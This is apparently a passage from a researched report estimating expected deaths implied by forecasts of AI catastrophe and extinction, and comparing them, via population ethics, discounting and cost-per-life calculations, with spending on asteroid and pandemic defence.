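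Most near-term expected deaths also come from disasters that humanity survives. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which implies at least 82,000 expected deaths from such disasters, about ten times the 8,300 from extinction.

The newer expert panel's median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts imply at least 17 million and 83 million expected deaths, counting even an extinction as killing only a tenth of humanity. The same calculation gives at least 18 million for the superforecasters' 2.13%.

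All these totals leave out smaller disasters, such as the 50-death events in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The range from 50 deaths to 830 million is enormous, and a 5% chance of an event that killed 10 million people, for example, would add 500,000 expected deaths.

### Why subtracting medians is only approximate

The 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors comes from subtracting one median from another, but the person in the middle of the group on catastrophe need not be in the middle on extinction. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

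| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| C | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The correct method is to subtract each person's extinction forecast from their catastrophe forecast, then take the median of the differences. For these three people that gives 1.9%, while subtracting the medians gives 1.5%. With other forecasts, the gap could be larger, or subtracting the medians could give the higher figure.

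The tournament's results show that such gaps can be large. The superforecasters' median extinction risks from AI, nuclear war, biological threats and natural causes add up to about 0.47%. When the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, the median was 1%. Part of the difference may come from causes missing from the list, and part may arise because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total. The 14.5 million is therefore a rough estimate, even without counting the uncertainty in the forecasts.

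### Median or mean

A few very high answers can raise a group's mean while hardly moving its median. In the tournament's first round, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance of AI extinction by 2030. In a group of 88, that answer alone would raise the mean by 0.25 percentage points, adding 21 million expected deaths by that date. The final median for the same date implies 8,300 expected deaths.

The pattern holds for the forecasts to 2100. Among all the tournament's participants, including experts but excluding the few who answered exactly zero, the median forecast converts to a risk of 0.0129% a year and the mean to 0.120%. At today's population, these risks imply 1.1 million and 10 million expected deaths a year, respectively.

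A good argument for the mean is that if every forecaster is equally likely to be right, the probability to use for expected deaths is the average of their answers. If one doctor says an operation carries a 1% risk of death, another says 21%, and both seem equally reliable, the patient has reason to treat the risk as 11%.

The argument is weaker when some people answer carelessly, because one large number can outweigh dozens of careful answers. The median protects against this, but it also ignores a careful minority who may have seen a real danger. Forecasters often use a third method, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For the same participants it gives 0.0055% a year, or about 455,000 expected deaths, less than half the median's toll. Very low answers pull it down strongly, so an answer of one in a billion affects the result far more than an answer of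 one in a thousand.

The three methods give yearly death tolls that differ by a factor of 22, even with the same forecasts. Correcting for population growth changes the toll among everyone by only about a fifth.

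## How does counting future generations change the total?

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI extinction implies 31.5 million expected deaths. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and these prevented lives should be counted separately because people who are never born do not die. The same 0.38% implies anywhere from under 100 million expected prevented lives to a number with more than 40 digits, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last and how far it would spread.

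### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for counting future generations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Those readers are right if we count only deaths. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 83 million more.

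Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, but a war that killed everyone would end human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

Most people do not share this view at first, but many adopt it when they think about the future. Shulman and Thornley report a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

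### How many lives could there be?

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned Parfit's billion years into a number. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each of them lives for 100 years, the future could hold

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

A 0.38% chance of losing 10¹⁶ future lives amounts to an expected loss of 38 trillion, or 1.2 million for every expected death among people alive today.

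Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) includes both, using scenarios from a report by Newberry. The table shows Bostrom's count and five of Newberry's.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Duration | Future lives | 0.38% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
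| Earth (Bostrom) | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | 3.8 × 10¹³ |
| Earth (Newberry) | 10 billion | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Earth with digital minds | 10¹⁴ | 1 million years | 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ | 3.8 × 10³³ |
| Milky Way with digital minds | 10³⁴ | 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁴² |

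Newberry's million years on Earth is roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. All the counts assume that humanity fills the available space and stays there, so they show what is possible rather than likely. Greaves and MacAskill calculate an expected number by weighting each scenario by its probability, and the largest scenario accounts for most of the total. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. They settle on at least 10²⁴, but also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that it does not rest entirely on speculative scenarios. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

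Demographic projections give far lower totals. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. With a 0.38% chance of extinction, the expected number of people never born is 76 to 114 million, only two to four times the expected deaths. The number is lower if extinction comes late, because many of these people would already have been born. But the projection extends today's low birth rates over many centuries, and a small chance that birth rates recover would greatly raise the expected number of future births.

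### The risk of extinction later

A humanity that survives AI could still die out from something else. Suppose that B people are born in each century and that every century carries the same extinction risk, r. Humanity reaches the next century with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Counting the present century in full, the expected number of births is

S = B + B(1 − r) + B(1 − r)² + …

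Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − B, and therefore

S = B ÷ r.

Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader category than extinction, at one in six. If every century carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last six centuries. At 125 million births a year, 75 billion people would be born in that time, and 0.38% of them is 285 million. This is about nine times the expected deaths among people alive today, but less than a hundred-thousandth of the 38 trillion implied by Bostrom's count.

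| Extinction risk per century | Expected births | 0.38% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 75 billion | 285 million |
| 1% | 1.25 trillion | 4.75 billion |
| 0.1% | 12.5 trillion | 47.5 billion |
| 1 in a million | 12.5 quadrillion | 47.5 trillion |

The 1% row fits the superforecasters best, since their median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. Combining their low AI estimate with Ord's one in six would mix the views of people who disagree about how dangerous the world is. Totals as large as Bostrom's require the risk to stay at about one in a million per century for an extremely long time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

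In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses the same kind of model to argue that pessimism about humanity's prospects weakens the case for preventing extinction. Lowering this century's risk by f percentage points saves f × B ÷ r lives in expectation, so doubling r, the risk in every century, halves the benefit. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century of births, whatever r is, because the same danger returns in the next century.

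Defenders of large totals reply that the danger is temporary. On this view, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised as the "time of perils", humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the one-in-six risk lasts for two centuries, including this one, and then drops to 0.1% per century. The expected number of lives prevented by a 0.38% risk of AI extinction then rises from 285 million to about 40 billion. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the number is only 291 million, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safer period.

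The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and risk then falls very far. Thorstad doubts that its supporters have shown either. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce the risk by orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed argument, modelling a society that grows richer, cares less about extra consumption and spends more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, although most of the feared risks come from technology, and that it assumes society spends optimally. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks.

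When later risk is uncertain, using only the most plausible value of r can understate the total. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is one in six per century and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected future is then about 125 trillion lives, nearly all of them from the 1% chance, and the expected number of prevented lives is 475 billion. Thorstad's correction removes the assumption that a long future is guaranteed, but the total can still be large unless long survival is extremely unlikely.

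### Discounting

Governments give less weight to costs and benefits that lie further in the future. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies use discount rates of between 2% and 7% a year. At 3%, a life 100 years from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today, and 2.6 million lives 500 years from now count for about one. With 125 million births a year and no later extinction risk at all, even an endless future has the weight of only

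125 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ 4.2 billion lives,

about half the number of people alive now. A 0.38% chance of losing it immediately would add 16 million prevented lives to the expected deaths.

Some reasons for discounting are unrelated to the worth of future people. Invested money grows, and an extra dollar matters less to someone richer. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that an economist can discount future consumption because people will be richer and still give equal weight to every generation's welfare. The future lives that extinction would prevent count for less only if welfare itself is discounted because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

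Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference, and that 38% of economists in a survey of specialists agreed. A person's date of birth does not seem to be a reason to care less about their suffering. The best counterargument is that people may owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future, as they owe more to their families. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this justifies enough discounting to defeat their argument. But even a very low discount rate removes the astronomical totals. At 0.1% a year, an endless future with 125 million annual births has the weight of 125 billion lives, and 0.38% of that is 475 million.

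### Would the survivors rebuild?

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden tested this assumption in three models of how people decide to have children.

In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land and food for each survivor, survivors have more children, and the population recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that halves the population keeps it at half the size it would have been until the norms change. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. People can then afford more children, but they also lose more income by taking time off to raise them. With one set of parameter values, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people, but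 not everyone, reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage than it kills.

Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by dividing the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost immediately. Extinction scores 1 because both percentages are 100. A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the world's factories, buildings and machines would also score 1 in standard economic models. Each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and birth rates would stay the same and the population would remain 50% lower.

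The superforecasters' forecasts imply a roughly 1.75% chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. If such a catastrophe killed 20% of people and left the population permanently 20% smaller, the expected loss would be 1.75% × 20% = 0.35% of all future lives, almost as much as the expected loss from extinction. If the population recovered fully within a few centuries, the loss would be negligible compared with the number of lives in a long future.

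Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on their exact numbers. The Malthusian model fits modern birth rates badly, but it could become relevant again if families with many children make up a growing share of the population, or if an AI-driven economy runs into limits on land or energy. Their ranking of what to fund also assumes that governments have already divided spending so that an extra dollar would do equal good for people alive today, whichever danger it went toward. Governments have never compared AI with other dangers that carefully. The result weakens the claim that preventing extinction is uniquely valuable, but it doesn't imply that extinction would be a smaller loss.

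### Do prevented lives count at all?

On the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so adding a happy person is good in much the same way as improving an existing life. Bostrom adopts a simple version, in which a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The best argument for this view is that it is impartial. Most people are glad that earlier generations did not let humanity die out, and it is hard to explain why the happiness of people in 2500 should matter if they will exist, yet it would be no loss if they never existed. But the view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with wonderful lives.

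Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who are never born don't exist to miss out on life. This explains why a couple who decide not to have a happy child wrong no one. On a strict version of this view, the total includes only the expected deaths, not the lives that extinction would prevent.

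Major policies also change who is born. If a government pollutes the planet and, as a result, different people are born 200 years later, those people can't say the pollution made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. It is then hard to explain what was wrong with the pollution on a strict person-affecting view. Greaves and MacAskill reject views on which outcomes containing different people can't be compared. "Wide" person-affecting views avoid the problem by matching people in one possible future with people in the other and comparing how well they live, even if they are different individuals.

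Intermediate views give prevented lives some weight, or count them only in some cases. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its quality exceeds a threshold set above the level of a life barely worth living. A critical-range view uses a range instead of a single threshold, and adding a life within that range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Both views avoid the repugnant conclusion while still counting the loss of excellent lives. Another view gives future people a modest positive weight, as Jones does in one version of the AI spending model. This fits the common belief that humanity's survival matters, but less than saving people who already exist.

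Giving prevented lives less weight than deaths keeps them from dominating the total only if the future is fairly short. If prevented lives count for 1% as much as deaths, the 285 million that follow from a one-in-six risk per century add the equivalent of 2.85 million deaths, less than a tenth of the 31.5 million expected deaths. At the same weight, Bostrom's 38 trillion add the equivalent of 380 billion deaths.

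An AI takeover differs from an asteroid impact because, as Greaves and MacAskill note, the AI might spread through space and create a vast population of other AIs, which might be conscious. On the total view, the loss from human extinction would then depend on how well those AIs lived. Their wellbeing would also matter on many person-affecting views, because a large population would exist whether or not the takeover happened. Counting only the human lives that extinction would prevent could therefore overstate or understate what is at stake.

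### Sacrifices by the living

If the lives that extinction would prevent count fully and the future is very long, even tiny reductions in extinction risk are worth almost any price. Bostrom calculates that with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. At the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation assigns to a statistical life, this comes to $1,420 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual output.

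The argument from future generations is meant to show that governments should do more about catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object that it also implies governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a slight chance of causing extinction. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone could restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and its caution about new technology could deprive people of cures for diseases.

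Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing policies that citizens reject. Neither point shows that future people lack value. Bostrom presents the priority on existential risk as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. The size of the overshoot also depends on how long humanity is expected to last. With 75 billion expected lives instead of 10¹⁶, the same reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point would save 750 lives in expectation, worth about $11 billion.

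Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to sacrifice for future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges. Refuges would protect few people alive today but could help survivors rebuild.

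## What is spent against asteroids, and for how many expected deaths?

Asteroids have killed almost nobody in recorded history, but *Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) estimates that impacts cause about 91 expected deaths a year worldwide. NASA now budgets more than $300 million a year for finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, which is more than $3 million per expected death.

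### From asteroid sizes to a yearly toll

The calculation multiplies the frequency of impacts of each size by the number of people such an impact would kill. Astronomers estimate how many asteroids of each size exist by counting the ones they have found and correcting for those their telescopes would have missed. Models of the orbits then give the chance of a collision. The National Research Council lists these approximate averages:

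| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | Possibly global |
| 5 km | 30 million years | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

To estimate deaths, researchers simulate impacts at random places on a population map. About 75% of the simulated impacts kill nobody because they hit the ocean or empty land. For asteroids wider than 1.5 km, the researchers assume worldwide fires and a collapse of the climate. Deaths in the model rise from 10% of humanity at 1.5 km to all of humanity above 10 km.

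If an asteroid of the 1-km class killed a tenth of today's population, the expected toll would be

830 million ÷ 700,000 ≈ 1,200 deaths a year.

Even if a 10-km asteroid would kill everyone, impacts of that size would add only 83 expected deaths a year, because they are rare. Most of the natural risk therefore comes from asteroids just large enough to cause a global disaster, and the total depends heavily on that threshold size. Some researchers put it at 2 or 3 km instead of 1.5. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) reports that NASA's 2003 estimate of about 150 deaths a year had a range of 36 to 813, mostly because of uncertainty about global effects.

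The frequencies are uncertain too. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. For the roughly 22,800 real asteroids wider than 140 m, that rate implies one impact every 11,000 years. One more or one fewer simulated hit would change the rate by a third, and two other recent studies found about one impact every 25,000 years.

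### Why surveys lower the toll

The expected death toll from asteroids falls each time astronomers track one and find it harmless, because until then they have to assume it has the average chance of hitting Earth for its size.

By 2010, astronomers had found nearly 85% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, and none of those threatened the Earth within a century. The estimate of expected deaths therefore fell from more than 1,000 a year to 91. The undiscovered 15% of large asteroids accounted for about as many expected deaths as all smaller asteroids together.

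The figure of 91 comes from the astronomer Alan Harris. *Detection of Earth-impacting asteroids with the next generation all-sky surveys* (2009) reports that he had earlier calculated a fall from about 1,100 to about 80 deaths a year. Harris also produced the 2012 estimate of 64 and, as GiveWell reports, projected a fall to 33 by 2030. These estimates are all updates of one scientist's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

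When governments decided to pay for the surveys, they could expect them to prevent up to 900 deaths a year, provided that deflection works. Nobody yet knew whether any of the asteroids was on a collision course, and if one had been, decades of warning might have allowed a space agency to deflect it. The asteroids the surveys found turned out to be harmless, so the surveys did not actually save 900 lives a year.

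### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Estimates of an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth can change quickly. In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m wide, which is large enough to devastate a city. Its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. The peak came in February 2025, and further observations ruled out an impact later that month.

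It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise and then suddenly fall. The first observations leave a wide range of possible paths, of which the Earth occupies a small part. As better measurements narrow the range, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the estimate rises. The estimate falls when the range no longer includes the Earth.

According to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, the high probability led the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories around the world, to issue its first threat notification. An intense observation campaign followed, but nobody had to plan a deflection or an evacuation.

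The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. According to ESA, astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but a team found two brief opportunities to use the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The new images showed that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 21,200 km.

Suppose an impact would have killed 100,000 people on average, after allowing for the chance that the asteroid hit the ocean. When the estimated chance of impact peaked, 2024 YR4 would have accounted for 3,100 expected deaths, about 34 times the annual figure for all undiscovered asteroids. That number fell to zero before the end of the month. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable measurement that could settle whether it will happen.

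Asteroids of this size are also the ones that surveys are most likely to miss. The National Research Council describes a simulation of a more powerful ten-year survey. More than 10% of the simulated asteroids wider than 50 m that hit Earth within 50 years did so before anyone saw them. Astronomers would typically recognise the rest as dangerous only weeks or months ahead. That is enough time to evacuate a city but not to deflect an asteroid, which takes years or decades.

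### What NASA and Europe spend

In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 m wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. NASA's planetary defense budget stayed below $4 million a year for most of the next five years, less than NASA headquarters' staff travel budget (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). It has since grown about ninetyfold.

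| Fiscal year | NASA planetary defence budget | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Actual |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | Actual |
| 2011 | $7.8 million | Actual |
| 2012 and 2013 | $20 million a year | Actual |
| 2014 and 2015 | $40 million a year | Actual |
| 2016 | $50 million | Actual |
| 2017 | $60 million | Actual |
| 2018 | $76 million | Actual |
| 2019 | $157 million | Actual |
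| 2022 | About $150 million | Press report |
| 2024 | $297 million | Actual |
| 2025 | About $300 million | Congress held NASA near its 2024 level |
| 2026 | About $338 million | Estimate |
| 2027 | $346 million | Planned in 2025 |
| 2028 | $81 million | Planned in 2025 |

The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier, the 2022 figure from Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, and those for 2024, 2027 and 2028 from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). The 2026 total is an estimate because NASA had not published its spending plan by 20 April 2026 (House Science Committee, *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, 2026). The estimate adds the $300 million Congress approved for a new telescope (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026) to the $38 million NASA requested for everything else.

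The telescope, NEO Surveyor, takes nearly nine-tenths of the money. It will search for asteroids in infrared light from space, and NASA officials expect it to help them reach the 90% target 15 years sooner than ground telescopes could. Nugent and colleagues cite estimates that astronomers had found 38% to 55% of these asteroids by mid-2023. The planned drop in 2028 comes entirely from NEO Surveyor, whose budget falls from $305.5 million to $37.1 million. A congressional appropriations committee has proposed $283.7 million for 2027 to keep the telescope's launch on schedule, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists.

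NASA's other large project was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, which accounts for about $314 million in Dreier's table, including projected costs. In 2022, the DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 m wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. A change this small can make an asteroid miss Earth if it happens many years before the expected impact.

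Europe's contribution is Hera, a spacecraft that launched in 2024 to examine the result with two smaller probes. The mission cost about $398 million over several years. ESA's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission* (2026) announced its arrival in October 2026. Tingley's *Europe unveils 1st close-up views of asteroid Dimorphos after NASA's DART impact* (2026) reports that ESA scheduled the release of its first close-up images of Dimorphos for 25 November.

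NASA's $338 million for 2026 comes to $3.7 million per expected death, assuming 91 expected deaths, or $5.3 million using Harris's later figure of 64. In 2009, spending was about $41,000 per expected death, again assuming 91. The 2026 figures include the cost of building a telescope that will operate for years, so spending per expected death will fall sharply if the budget drops as planned in 2028.

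### Chevalier's calculation

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) used asteroid defence to test whether governments pay as much to avoid extinction as the value of a statistical life implies they should. *Existential AI risk* responds to Jones's argument that the United States should spend a substantial share of its income on reducing AI risk.

Chevalier starts with two kinds of impact. One that could cause the collapse of civilisation has a chance of 1 in 700,000 a year. A "city-killer" has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of hitting the United States if it comes, because the country covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. The yearly risk to the country is then

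1/700,000 + (1/20,000 × 2%) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Chevalier guesses that NASA's programme has halved this risk, a reduction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation. At a "generously estimated" cost of $3 billion, the programme spends roughly $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. The calculation assumes that each dollar reduces the risk equally. Chevalier acknowledges that other assumptions would raise the cost per life, but concludes that spending is probably low.

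This counts a city-killer as if it would kill every American. If city-killers are left out, the programme saves about 2,430 lives at $1.2 million each. Including them at a more realistic toll barely changes the result, because even a million deaths per impact would add only five expected lives saved.

The chance of an impact by an asteroid about 1 km wide is 1 in 700,000 a year. In the National Research Council's model, even a 1.5 km asteroid kills only a tenth of humanity. If such an impact killed a tenth of Americans, the programme would prevent 243 expected American deaths, at about $12 million each.

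Chevalier also calculates the risk as if nobody had yet searched for asteroids. But GiveWell reports that by 2011 NASA had tracked about 93% of those wider than 1 km, before spending most of the $3 billion. Harris's estimate of 64 deaths a year is a better baseline. Halving that for ten years would save 320 people worldwide, about 13 of them American.

| Assumption | American lives saved | Cost per American life |
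| --- | --- | --- |
| Chevalier's original | 4,080 | $0.7 million |
| Without city-killers | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| Large impacts kill a tenth of Americans | 243 | $12 million |
| Starting from 64 deaths a year worldwide | 13 | $230 million |

The cost per life in the last row looks extravagant only because it leaves out the 96% of beneficiaries who live outside the United States. If everyone is counted, the cost is $9.4 million per life, slightly above Jones's benchmark and below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. Chevalier describes the reduction in risk as permanent, since a tracked asteroid needs only occasional checks, and over 50 years the cost would fall to about $1.9 million per life before discounting and upkeep. Because reasonable changes to the assumptions can remove or reverse the tenfold shortfall, it does not reliably show that the United States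 undervalues protection from catastrophe.

### A cross-check from AI Impacts

In *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, examined what it would cost each year to lower the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. It used asteroids and climate change as stand-ins because better cost data exist for them.

The asteroid estimate assumes spending of $250 million a year, a 50% chance of stopping an extinction-level impact, and a natural rate of one such impact every 100 million years. Spending at that level from 2015 to 2100 would lower the probability of extinction by 0.000043 percentage points. Scaled up proportionally, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $58.1 billion a year. The climate estimates range from $1.1 billion a year for cooling the planet artificially to $3.5 trillion a year for cutting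 emissions.

The asteroid estimate implies a cost of about $6 million per life saved. Spending $250 million a year for 86 years comes to $21.5 billion, and with today's population the reduction in risk saves about 3,600 lives in expectation. The cost per life is close to the $9.4 million from Harris's baseline, but far above the roughly $50,000 that Chevalier's method gives if it counts everyone in the world and leaves out city-killers. Most of the difference from Chevalier's figure comes from the odds. Chevalier uses 1 in 700,000 a year, which is more than 140 times AI Impacts' 1 in 100 million, a figure that covers only asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction.

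No amount of spending on asteroid defence, whether $58.1 billion or more, could achieve the 0.01% reduction, because the entire extinction risk in the model up to 2100 is 0.000086%, less than a hundredth of that. The risk may be lower still, because NASA believes it has already found every near-Earth asteroid about 10 km wide. Large comets remain a danger, though, and current technology might not be able to deflect objects that big.

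AI Impacts also points out that asteroid programmes protect against smaller disasters, so counting their whole cost as spending against extinction makes preventing extinction look too expensive. Early spending on a neglected problem such as AI might achieve more per dollar than average spending on a mature programme. But engineers know roughly how to deflect an asteroid, while nobody has a comparably well-understood way to remove the risk from AI.

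### Why budgets stay small

Chevalier suggests several reasons why spending might fall below the value of the lives at risk. One is that deflecting an asteroid protects people everywhere, so each country has an incentive to let others pay. Even on a generous estimate of $193 million a year, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries contribute almost nothing. Free riding explains these low budgets better than the American one, since the United States pays for most of a programme that mainly benefits people elsewhere.

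People may also find it hard to judge how much to spend on a very unlikely disaster. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought the agency should not do it. Sending astronauts to the Moon was a top priority for 12%, according to Futurism. But people can support a programme without knowing whether it should cost $30 million or $3 billion, and voters have little basis for complaining that a budget is too small. A third possibility is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

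The history of the budget suggests that it grew partly for reasons other than the danger from asteroids. Dreier notes that the arguments for finding asteroids were the same in 2019 as in 2005, and traces two of the early increases to NASA's plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because the Maryland laboratory that would build the spacecraft had no other planetary mission planned. If so, the sums are weak evidence of how much Americans would pay to save a life, and Chevalier's implied value partly reflects decisions about other things.

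Chevalier expects free riding to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because countries can profit from developing AI quickly but not from leaving an asteroid on course. If the United States accepted costly limits on AI to reduce the risk, a poorer country with more to gain from growth might keep developing AI quickly and undo some of that reduction.

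## What is spent against pandemics, and for how many expected deaths?

One large simulation of future pandemics gives an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, about six times the 404,000 implied by a 0.38% chance of AI extinction. A calculation from the historical record gives roughly 260,000 a year. By either estimate, the world would have to spend at least about a trillion dollars a year preparing for pandemics to match what NASA spends per expected death from asteroids.

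### From past epidemics to a yearly average

Severe pandemics are so rare that the average number of deaths a year depends on when the count begins. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of 32 million deaths for the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, or 5.7 deaths per thousand people in each of three years. The same death rate today would kill about 142 million people over three years. Covid-19 caused an estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. With the influenza deaths scaled to today's population, the two pandemics average 1.4 million deaths a year from 1918 to 2026. Starting the count in 1921 excludes the influenza pandemic and lowers the average tenfold, to 140,000. Both averages leave out smaller pandemics, such as those of 1957 and 1968.

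Marani and colleagues therefore collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments have since changed how epidemics end. For the 182 epidemics with a known duration and death toll, they calculated an intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They then fitted a curve showing how much rarer intense epidemics are than mild ones. Assuming the curve still holds, they used the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often new ones start now.

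By this method, a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should recur every 400 years on average, with a range of 332 to 489. Around 1918 the interval was 91 years, because new epidemics were more frequent then. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the interval would fall from 400 years to 127. The estimate for a pandemic like Covid-19 was 59 years. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) used a corrected version of the same work and estimated the same interval at about 105 years.

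Marani and colleagues give no average yearly death toll, and the average implied by their curve is infinite unless intensity is capped. For severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding an intensity i falls in proportion to i^(−0.71). A pandemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare, and each tenfold increase in intensity adds roughly twice as many expected deaths as the one before. Most of the expected deaths come from the largest pandemics, for which there is the least evidence.

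Glennerster and colleagues limit the curve to 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, which corresponds to the highest credible estimate for 1918, 100 million deaths. In their version, the yearly chance of an epidemic with an intensity above i is approximately

H(i) = 0.35 × 0.38 × (1 + 1.41 × i ÷ 0.0113)^(−1/1.41).

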